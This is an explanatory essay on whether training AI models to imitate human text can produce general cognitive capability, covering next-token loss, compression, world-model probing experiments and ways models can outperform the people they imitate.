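# Whether imitating human text, images and video can produce general cognitive capability

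## What it means for imitation to suffice

Imitation learning trains an AI system to reproduce recorded behaviour. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin this way. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of human writing. Similar training on pictures and film produces models that interpret images or generate video.

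Researchers disagree about how much ability imitation can produce. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the other methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system on its own attempts and strengthening those that earn a higher reward), thinks agents should learn from their own experience rather than from people. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. The alternatives are also attracting money. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who back pure reinforcement learning or "world models" that learn to simulate an environment.

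### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments drawn from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation gives a list of 201,088 tokens for that family of models, and training text that runs to trillions of tokens. At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token on its list, given everything that came before. Training compares those probabilities with the token that the writer actually put there. The measure of error, the loss, is

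L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens to predict, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it.

Suppose a text opens with "Snow is" and continues "white and cold", with each of those last three words being one token. The model gives "white" a probability of 0.25, then "and" 0.5, then "cold" 0.125. The negative natural logs are 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079. Their average, 1.386, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4 here, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. With logs to base 2, the same loss is 2 bits per token. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that this is also the average storage each token would need in a file compressed with the model's predictions. Training then adjusts the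 weights slightly to make the recorded text more likely. If the probability of "cold" rises to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.155 and the perplexity to about 3.2.

Log-perplexity depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so scores from different model families are hard to compare, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Comparisons work better on a fixed text kept out of training, the method behind the figures for 13 OpenAI models that Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Raschka (2026) also notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than success at tasks.

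### Why prediction is a form of imitation

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a system to take the action an expert was recorded taking in each situation. Developers of self-driving cars have used it with human drivers, where the situation is the view of the road and the action is the turn of the wheel. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction in the same terms. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only effect of an action is to add that token to the text. Minimising the loss above is then exactly behaviour cloning, with the writers of the training text as the experts.

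Training aims to match the full distribution of what writers do. Suppose that after "Snow is white and", 60% of writers put "cold" and 40% put "soft". A model that assigns those words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673 at that position, while a model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.984. The same arithmetic applies to any subject, so if 40% of writers got a sum wrong in some context, the model with the lowest loss would also get it wrong 40% of the time in that context.

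Rohatgi and colleagues also restate a guarantee from earlier work. If the network can represent the writers' behaviour exactly, then with enough data the trained model's output approaches theirs, however long the text. By any bounded measure of quality, the model's average performance therefore approaches the writers' average in the same contexts. The guarantee does not hold if the network cannot represent the writers exactly, which is the realistic case for all the text on the internet, and small errors may then build up over a long output. Training also differs from use. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how the model always predicts from the true earlier tokens during training, whereas it has to continue from its own tokens when it generates text.

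### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, the model may answer it or list more questions, since both occur in the text it was trained on.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them, usually with the same loss. This is still imitation, but of a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset.

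In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely. The score may come from a second model fitted to people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum has the right answer. The weights change in much the same way as in pretraining, but the model now learns from its own scored text. In this stage models learn to write long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer. The stage can be long. Microsoft AI (2026) describes building its MAI-Thinking-1 model with an RL process meant to keep improving it over many thousands of steps.

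Raschka gives the usual account, in which pretraining equips the model with knowledge and the later stages let it use that knowledge. Part of the dispute is whether the two roles are that separate.

Today's leading models go through all of these stages, so their successes alone don't establish what imitation can do without the other stages. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on Sutton*, cites gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and whole working applications written by AI. Both came from models trained with RL. Crediting either result to imitation or to reward would require comparing the same model before and after the RL stage, or finding a model that never went through RL.

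### What counts as general cognitive capability

General cognitive capability here means competence across the intellectual tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones and long ones such as research. The closest published definition is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, working memory and on-the-spot reasoning, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, so a model can be excellent in several areas without being general. A system could score 100% and still lack general capability as defined here, because a well-educated adult need not be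 able to do original research.

Embodied skill, unlike cognitive capability, is skill at acting through a physical body, such as handling objects. A surgeon needs cognitive capability to plan an operation and embodied skill to close the wound. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skill and touch, and *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) observes that a system could score 95% on cognitive tests of this kind and still lack motor control. *Physical AI* (2026) draws the boundary more widely, aiming for a "physical" general intelligence that combines broad understanding with reliable action in the world. The boundary is partly conventional, and *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) remarks that our culture has long treated penmanship as intelligence and manual dexterity as "mere" skill. The distinction is still useful because imitation might suffice for one but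 not the other.

Benchmark scores are evidence of general capability, not proof of it, because a benchmark is a fixed list of tasks and a developer can raise a score by training on similar tasks. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues avoid a fixed dataset and instead describe kinds of task that anyone can test with fresh examples.

How fast a system learns is also a separate question from what it can do after training. A language model is a slow learner by human standards, since it sees far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. But some tasks themselves require learning. Someone who spends a year on a research problem builds up knowledge that nobody had at the start, and a system that could not do the equivalent would fail at the task, however much it knew on the first day. The ability to build lasting new knowledge and skill from experience after the main training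 is over is called continual learning.

### Three claims about imitation

People who say that imitation is enough, or that it is not, may have any of three claims in mind.

- The strict claim: imitation alone, with no training on reward, can yield general cognitive capability.
- The elicitation claim: imitation supplies the ability, and later training only draws it out.
- The foundation claim: imitation supplies a starting point from which learning by reward can reach general cognitive capability.

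The best evidence for the strict claim would be a model never trained on reward that handled long, unfamiliar intellectual work as well as capable people do. Evidence against it is harder to find, because the claim is about what imitation can do, and a better predictor might succeed where today's fail. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that general intelligence requires pretraining on reward. They gave language models algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning was overfitted to their training data. This shows a weakness in the models they tested, but not that the weakness is permanent. Stronger evidence would be an ability that stopped improving while the loss kept falling, or a demonstration that human text, images and video lack something the ability needs.

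Pachocki's wording often suggests the elicitation claim. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking" a capability of pretrained models. The claim gains support if a base model, with good prompting or many tries, solves the same problems as its RL-trained successor, and loses support if the successor solves problems the base model still can't.

Whether a task is "out of reach" for a base model depends on how many attempts the model gets and how much help, so a fair test of the elicitation claim has to fix both in advance. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an invented case in which imitation raises the chance of completing a task from the negligible odds of random typing to 0.1%, and RL raises it from 0.1% to 90%. Counting each doubling of the probability as one bit, Byrnes credits imitation with 322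 bits and RL with 10. By that measure imitation contributes almost all of the improvement, though the last 10 bits turn a useless system into a dependable one. Byrnes also considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A base model that gets each step right 10% of the time would solve it once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. Raising the rate to 95% per step lets the model solve it more than a third of the time. Byrnes does not regard that as a new path to a solution, but someone who cares about what a system can finish might call it a new ability.

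The foundation claim requires the least of imitation, and it could be true even if every base model remained mediocre. Patel defends a version of it, arguing that nobody could have trained a model to olympiad gold by reward alone, because the process needs a reasonable prior (a starting sense of which outputs are plausible) and human data supplies one. Byrnes's invented numbers illustrate the need for a prior, since RL can reinforce the successes of a system that succeeds once in a thousand tries but has nothing to reinforce in one that types at random.

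The foundation claim would be weakened if gains from reward ran out well short of general capability, or if starting from imitation did harm. Han and colleagues' research group, Improbable AI, argues that starting from imitation does harm because it can trap a model in a local optimum, a state that no small change improves. The group thinks models should learn reasoning by RL from scratch. Its example is the step from AlphaGo, a Go program that began with human games, to AlphaZero, which used none. The group found that reward-first training generalised better in Go and in small synthetic tasks. In those settings a beginner's random moves still earn an informative score, so it is doubtful how far this result applies to writing a proof.

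If RL gave a model abilities that its base model wholly lacked, that would weaken the elicitation claim, support the foundation claim, and leave the strict claim unaffected. Some results don't distinguish between the claims. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a given base-model perplexity rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models. Something besides better prediction is clearly contributing, but it could be drawing out existing abilities or adding new ones.

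### Three test cases

The cleanest evidence for the strict claim is a base model solving a problem from a prompt, provided the prompt does not give the solution away and the problem was not in the training data. The model may write out its reasoning, since it learned to do that from people who wrote out theirs. Drawing a thousand answers and keeping the one that passes a check gives less clean evidence. No reward has changed the weights, but the checker selected the answer, so the result shows that the model had the ability without showing that it could use it unaided. Recent base models are a further complication because the web now holds a good deal of text by RL-trained models, and a base model trained on it may have imitated behavior that came from reward.

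A model fine-tuned on expert solutions is still an imitator if the experts are people. Its success then supports the strict claim, but it supports the elicitation claim only if the fine-tuning was light, since a few hundred examples may draw out an ability while a few million may teach it. Often, though, the expert is another model. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), a language model wrote the example responses, and the researchers trained a second model on them with a behaviour-cloning loss before starting RL. The formula is the same as the one above, but the behaviour being copied need not be human. Byrnes's rule of crediting copied reasoning to RL if it came out of someone else's RL is sensible here.

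A model trained by RL on its own attempts falls outside the strict claim, whatever it achieves. Its success may support either of the other two claims, depending on what the base model could already do. Reward can also help without adding information about the task. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) asked why RL fine-tuning often beats fitting a model directly to the same preference data. They found most support for an explanation that applies when good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. In that case, a simple judge can be learned from little data, and RL then needs to search only among the behaviours that such a judge would rate best.

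## Why predicting human text can require more than copying it

Training a network to predict human text should give it a model of the world and of human reasoning if three premises are true. The premises are that people produce text by reasoning about a world, that predicting this text very well requires a model of their reasoning and of the world, and that training pushes a network towards predicting very well. This argument is the main reply to the common objection that a system trained to continue text only has to learn which words tend to follow which.

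Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known example in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to announce the culprit's name. To predict the next word with confidence, a reader has to have solved the case. In an interview the same month, Sutskever told Patel more generally that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that gave rise to it.

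### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can be harder than writing it. He uses "imitator" for a system whose output only has to pass for a person's, while a predictor has to assign high probability to the words a particular person wrote next. Next-token prediction is still imitation learning in the technical sense, so his distinction is about how demanding the training task is.

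One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Someone can write a line of that page by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A model given "8,633" has to find the factors to predict "89". Its loss on that token is about 4.6 bits if it guesses evenly among the 25 primes below 100, and almost zero if it can factor the number. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers, but the example shows that predicting text may require an ability the writer didn't use.

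AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a more natural example, in which doctors write notes on patients with a new disease that none of them understands. They can record a fever just by taking a patient's temperature, but predicting it from the earlier notes requires some understanding of the disease. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, since its content depends on how the world works and the author only reports it.

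Predicting human mistakes may also require more than copying them, so having to reproduce them need not limit a model's ability. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone she knows well and reproduces that person's mistakes without being prone to them herself. Suppose a pupil who always forgets to carry works out 17 × 6 and writes 62. A good way to predict that answer is to know both how to multiply and what this pupil does wrong.

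Yudkowsky concludes that GPT models train on a harder task than being a human. Some commenters on the post objected that human life also contains tasks that nobody does perfectly. Yudkowsky endorsed the more modest claim that predicting text, like playing chess or calculating digits of pi, leaves room for improvement beyond human ability. The training objective therefore doesn't limit a model to the writers' ability, because better predictions still lower the loss after the model has matched them. We can't infer from this how far any actual network will get.

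### Prediction as compression

Sutskever also makes the case through compression. To compress data well, a program has to find the regularities hidden in it. His early evidence was a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews.

The link between prediction and compression is exact. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress a file. In the earlier example, "Snow is white and cold", the model gives probabilities of 0.25 for "white", 0.5 for "and" and 0.125 for "cold". The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "white" gets a slice 1/4 wide. It divides that slice in the same way, giving "and" half of it, or 1/8, and then "cold" an eighth of that, or 1/64.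 The encoder only has to store a number inside the last slice, which takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits plus an overhead of at most 2. A decoder with the same model can recover the words by repeating the steps. If the model had given "cold" a probability of 0.25, the last slice would be 1/32 wide and the file one bit shorter. Without a predictive model, the three tokens would take 54 bits, because picking each one from a list of about 200,000 takes 18.

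Greene tried this with Qwen3, a family of models with public weights, on news articles published a year after the models came out. The conventional compressor zstd needed 2.47 bits for each byte of text, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) needed 0.80, and a 14-billion-parameter model needed 0.60. The models also compressed *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely invented language, better than zstd did, but by a smaller margin. The 14-billion-parameter model needed 1.87 bits per byte and zstd needed 3.25.

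Those figures leave out the model, which the decoder also needs. The smallest model takes up 600 megabytes, while the news text takes up one, and Greene estimates that the model would beat zstd only once there were about 2.88 gigabytes of text to compress. The sender can avoid sending the weights if sender and receiver start from identical random weights and train in step, with the sender encoding each batch of text before either of them trains on it. The length of the file is then the sum of the losses over the training run, plus a short program. Memorising a passage shortens this file only if the passage, or something like it, appears again.

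Researchers have long known how to make a good compressor from a good predictor. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that the reverse is possible for efficient monotone compressors, which preserve order. If one text comes before another in dictionary order, so does its compressed version. Let H be the entropy of the source, the lowest average file length that any compressor could reach. If a model's average loss on a complete text is at most H + δ bits, arithmetic coding turns it into a monotone compressor that averages at most H + δ + 2 bits. Conversely, any efficient monotone compressor that averages H + δ bits yields a next-token predictor whose average loss on a complete text is at most H + δ bits.

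To build the predictor, Mazor and colleagues feed random bits to the decompressor. A text that compresses to k bits comes out with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, because a random string begins with those k bits that often. Since the compressor preserves order, the random strings that produce texts with a given opening are consecutive, so a program can find the first and last by binary search and count them. Dividing the count for "Snow is white" by the count for "Snow is" gives the probability that "white" comes next.

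The condition about order matters if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hash, a string computed from a piece of text that is hard to turn back into that text. Suppose a file lists hashes, each followed by the password it came from. A compressor can store only the passwords and recompute the hashes. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to predict each hash before seeing the password, and then it can't work out the password from the hash. Mazor and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, some data can be compressed perfectly even though every efficient predictor uses extra bits in proportion to the length of the text.

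The theorem therefore shows that prediction and compression are not the same thing, despite the slogan, since a good compressor may be useless as a predictor. It adds little to the case that prediction leads to understanding, because Mazor and colleagues treat the model as a black box. Their result covers every predictor with the same loss, whether it reasons or relies on a huge stock of shortcuts. They mention the old hypothesis that intelligence is closely related to compression as motivation, but the theorem does not establish it.

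### How much of the loss depends on understanding

The premise about where text comes from is the least controversial of the three. Most writing comes from someone thinking about something, although some text is boilerplate and people leave a great deal out.

Whether good prediction requires a model of the world depends on how good the prediction has to be. Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects, and a model's loss averages 2 bits per token, or 200,000 bits in total. A model that can identify the suspects but not the culprit assigns each a probability of one eighth, so its loss on the culprit's name is 3 bits. A model that can work out the culprit assigns the right name a probability of 0.9, which reduces that loss to about 0.15 bits. Solving the murder therefore lowers the loss on the whole book by less than 0.002%. A model could also get some of that reduction without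 solving the case, by using genre conventions such as the first suspect usually being innocent.

A network can improve for a long time without understanding plots, because learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases lowers its loss much more. Once it has learned these, it can lower its loss further only on the harder tokens, and a large collection of text contains a great many of them. The argument should therefore apply more strongly to a very good predictor than to a mediocre one.

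Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, examined how far the premise holds in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games. They proved that a model which always allows exactly the valid next tokens has recovered all the rules. However, a model that is nearly always right may have recovered none of them. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the position, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns so rarely fill up. If the players chose their columns at random, the model's loss would also be close to the minimum.

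The remaining premise, that training pushes networks towards very good prediction, has held so far, since the loss has kept falling at the leading laboratories. But a network's design limits how low the loss can go. Yudkowsky points out that people spend hours or days on some of the text a model trains on, while the model has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, set by its layers. The lowest loss a real network can reach may therefore be well above that of a predictor with unlimited time. Training also reinforces anything that lowers the loss, which could be a model of the world or a collection of rules of thumb.

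### Looking for world models inside networks

Researchers have tried to find out which of the two a network learns, mostly in small worlds where they can compute the true state. The classic experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move from game records. These records listed only the squares played and never showed the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a small model that predicts a given fact from a network's internal activity, and it could recover the contents of the board. The network, Othello-GPT, became standard evidence that sequence prediction can produce a world model.

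Many similar studies followed. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists five that probed for the Othello board. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites work that found geographical coordinates inside language models trained on ordinary text. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it to make predictions.

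Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers use an internal street map, as well as whether they have one. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into sequences of directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three did very well on the older tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

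The new tests use the fact that two routes ending at the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, must have the same possible continuations. The Vafa team scored how reliably each model's predictions followed this rule, with 1 as a perfect score. The two models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. Ordinary mistakes could not explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

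These faults made some of the models fragile. The researchers replaced some of each model's turns with other legal turns, as a road closure might. The shortest-route model's journeys were valid 99% of the time with no detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. The random-walk model still produced valid journeys 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. Similarly, an Othello model trained on championship games did badly on the new tests, while one trained on synthetic games did well.

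The variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal. Drivers taking the shortest route and Othello champions avoid most of the situations they could get into, and a network trained only on their choices can predict well without learning what happens in the others. Human writing is purposeful in the same way, but it is far more varied than taxi routes, and it includes accounts of mistakes and of what people did next. It is hard to say which of the two experiments human writing resembles more.

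Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models of the time on logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues as allowing the same further statements. A model can find the answer to a puzzle without treating every partly specified case consistently. Today's models are much stronger, so the score is out of date.

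### Kepler, Newton and the orbit experiments

A network might also represent its world accurately and still fail to apply that representation to anything new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planets. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law explained much besides orbits. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact).

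They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if the network had already been using something like Newton's law, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. They got a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search recovered the correct law when they applied it to a simple model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

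In Othello, too, the networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same legal moves, which is about all a move predictor needs to know about the board. But in the same paper, a transformer trained to judge which player had more discs reached 96% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75% if it started from random weights. Learning to predict moves had taught it something useful about the board, though not a complete model of it.

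In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with planets partly to the format of the data. The earlier experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network began with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. A probe of the trained network recovered positions only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86, and calculating an inverse-square force requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that the networks learned to recover from small errors.

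What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When they had the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When they had only the last two, probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The first kind of network resembles Kepler's account of orbits, and the second resembles Newton's. The Kepler-like network made better predictions.

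This is a problem for the claim that better prediction leads to deeper understanding. An ellipse is a good model of an undisturbed orbit, and the training data contained no other kind, so the loss did not favor a more general law. If the data had included planets that pull one another off course, fitting ellipses would have made the network's predictions less accurate. The results also rely on probes, which can't show that the network uses the information they find.

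None of these small networks was trained on text about physics. Human text contains both observations and people's explanations of them, so a language model can learn Newton's law from a textbook instead of discovering it from a table of positions. But it may still fail to apply the law when nobody has said it is relevant. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, labelled only as "outcomes", and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models would presumably have done better if the prompt had mentioned gravity, so the test measured whether they recognised the law without a hint. They had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about imitation in particular.

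## How a model can outperform the people it imitates

A model trained on human text writes what it predicts a person would write. The usual argument for a human ceiling on imitation is that, as the loss falls, the model's output comes to resemble that of the people in its data, so its performance should level off at about theirs. For example, a model that predicts weak chess players perfectly will play weak chess, whatever its network has learned about the game.

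*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) defines a model as "transcending" its sources if its average score on a set of test questions is higher than that of the best person who produced its data. The paper describes three ways this can happen. In skill denoising, the model cancels out errors that people make independently of one another. In skill selection, it answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In skill generalization, it combines pieces of knowledge that no single person had put together.

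### Cancelling mistakes

A language model only supplies probabilities, and a program then has to pick a token. In plain sampling, the program picks each option as often as its probability indicates. In temperature sampling, it first raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ_z p(z)^(1/T)

Here p(y) is the model's probability for option y, q(y) is the adjusted probability, and the sum runs over all options. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely options.

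Suppose that in some chess position, players find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make one of four mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them exactly assigns the same probabilities, so with plain sampling it also plays the best move 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 for the best move and 0.01 for each mistake. Dividing by the total of 0.40 then gives the best move a probability of 90%. At a temperature close to zero, the model always plays the best move.

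*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model needs some such adjustment if all the experts answer the same questions equally often. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. Under plain sampling, its expected score is then the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. Picking the most probable answer amounts to holding a vote among the experts, and the vote can score higher than any of them. The paper also proves that if the most probable answers outscore the best expert, sampling at any low enough temperature does too.

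The vote can succeed even if the experts are often guessing. Suppose two experts each know a different half of a subject and guess at random on the other half. If every question has ten possible answers, each expert scores 55%. On any question, one expert knows the answer and the other has a one in ten chance of guessing it, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and each wrong answer 0.05. Sampling from these probabilities also scores 55%, but always choosing the most likely answer scores 100%.

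The same method backfires if most people make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of players make a tempting but bad capture, 30% find the best move and 10% play something else. Plain sampling finds the best move 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 that drops to about 20% (0.09 out of 0.46), and near zero the model always makes the capture. Votes among language models can fail the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

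### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested denoising by training transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of chess games from Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves and the result, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

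At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. They were still no better than Stockfish at the weakest of the three strengths. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the best player in its training data, which is what the proof predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Stockfish estimated the 1000-cap model's chance of winning after each move it might have played. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

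The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data was not varied enough. In common positions, the players in the 1000-cap data chose the widest range of moves and those in the 1500-cap data the narrowest. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes random blunders, but that more than random blunders separates a player rated 1500 from one rated 2000. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size cannot play much above 1500 without being given the board position.

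Abreu and colleagues had more control over the errors because they invented the experts. They built a large collection of facts about fictional people and places and gave each simulated expert a random 20% of the facts and false versions of the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by 100 of these experts. At temperature zero, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly, four times the score of any expert. With plain sampling, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

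The right answer won there with only about a fifth of the votes because the wrong votes were scattered. Human errors are rarely scattered like this, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, because people who don't know a subject tend to share misconceptions about it.

Lowering the temperature also works less directly on long answers than on chess moves, because people can word the same answer in many ways. A common alternative is to sample several chains of thought and choose the most common final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points without further training.

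### Choosing the right source

People mostly write about what they know, which can help a model outperform them even with plain sampling. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly and 30% of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, a model that imitates them also scores 60%. But if the doctor writes 90% of the medical text and the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. The earlier proof does not apply here because the two experts no longer answer each question equally often.

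Abreu and colleagues give a condition that any such gain requires. For two experts a and b, it is

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is expert a's expected score on question x, g(a|x) is the share of text on that question that comes from a, and E is the average over the test questions. On balance, whoever is better on a question has to write more about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. An expert who is better at everything and writes most of the text satisfies it, and a plain imitator of the two experts would still do worse than that expert alone.

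In the matching experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each expert knowledge of some areas. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, GPT-2 reached nearly perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about areas they didn't know.

The economist Tom Cunningham, who listed similar mechanisms earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), points out that the condition sometimes fails. On conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the people who write most may know least, and a model that imitates them would do worse than an average person. A prompt that suggests a well-informed author can help, but only if well-informed people have written enough on the subject for the model to learn from them.

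### Combining what different people know

A vote can't produce an answer that nobody gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this to systems that choose among several models' answers. If all the models get the same fraction β of the questions wrong, no vote or other method of choosing can score above 1 − β. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models all failed the same 5.2%, so the limit was 94.8%. The limit for a model that chooses among human answers is the share of questions that at least one person in its data could answer.

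This limit applies to each choice separately, so a long piece of work can still be better than anything its sources produced. In a 20-step task like the one Byrnes considers, people who get each step right 60% of the time succeed about once in 27,000 attempts. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, as in the chess example at a temperature of 0.5, succeeds 12% of the time. Nobody in the data may ever have finished the task, even though people often get each step right. Denoising could therefore matter a lot for long intellectual work, if people's errors at each step are independent.

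Skill generalization goes further, since it can allow a model to answer a question that every source would get wrong. Suppose one writer knows where a singer was born and another knows who is mayor of that town. Neither can name the mayor of the singer's birthplace, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues argue that training that favours simple solutions can lead a network to combine facts in this way. Once the data contains enough such questions, a general rule for joining two facts is simpler than a memorised answer to each question.

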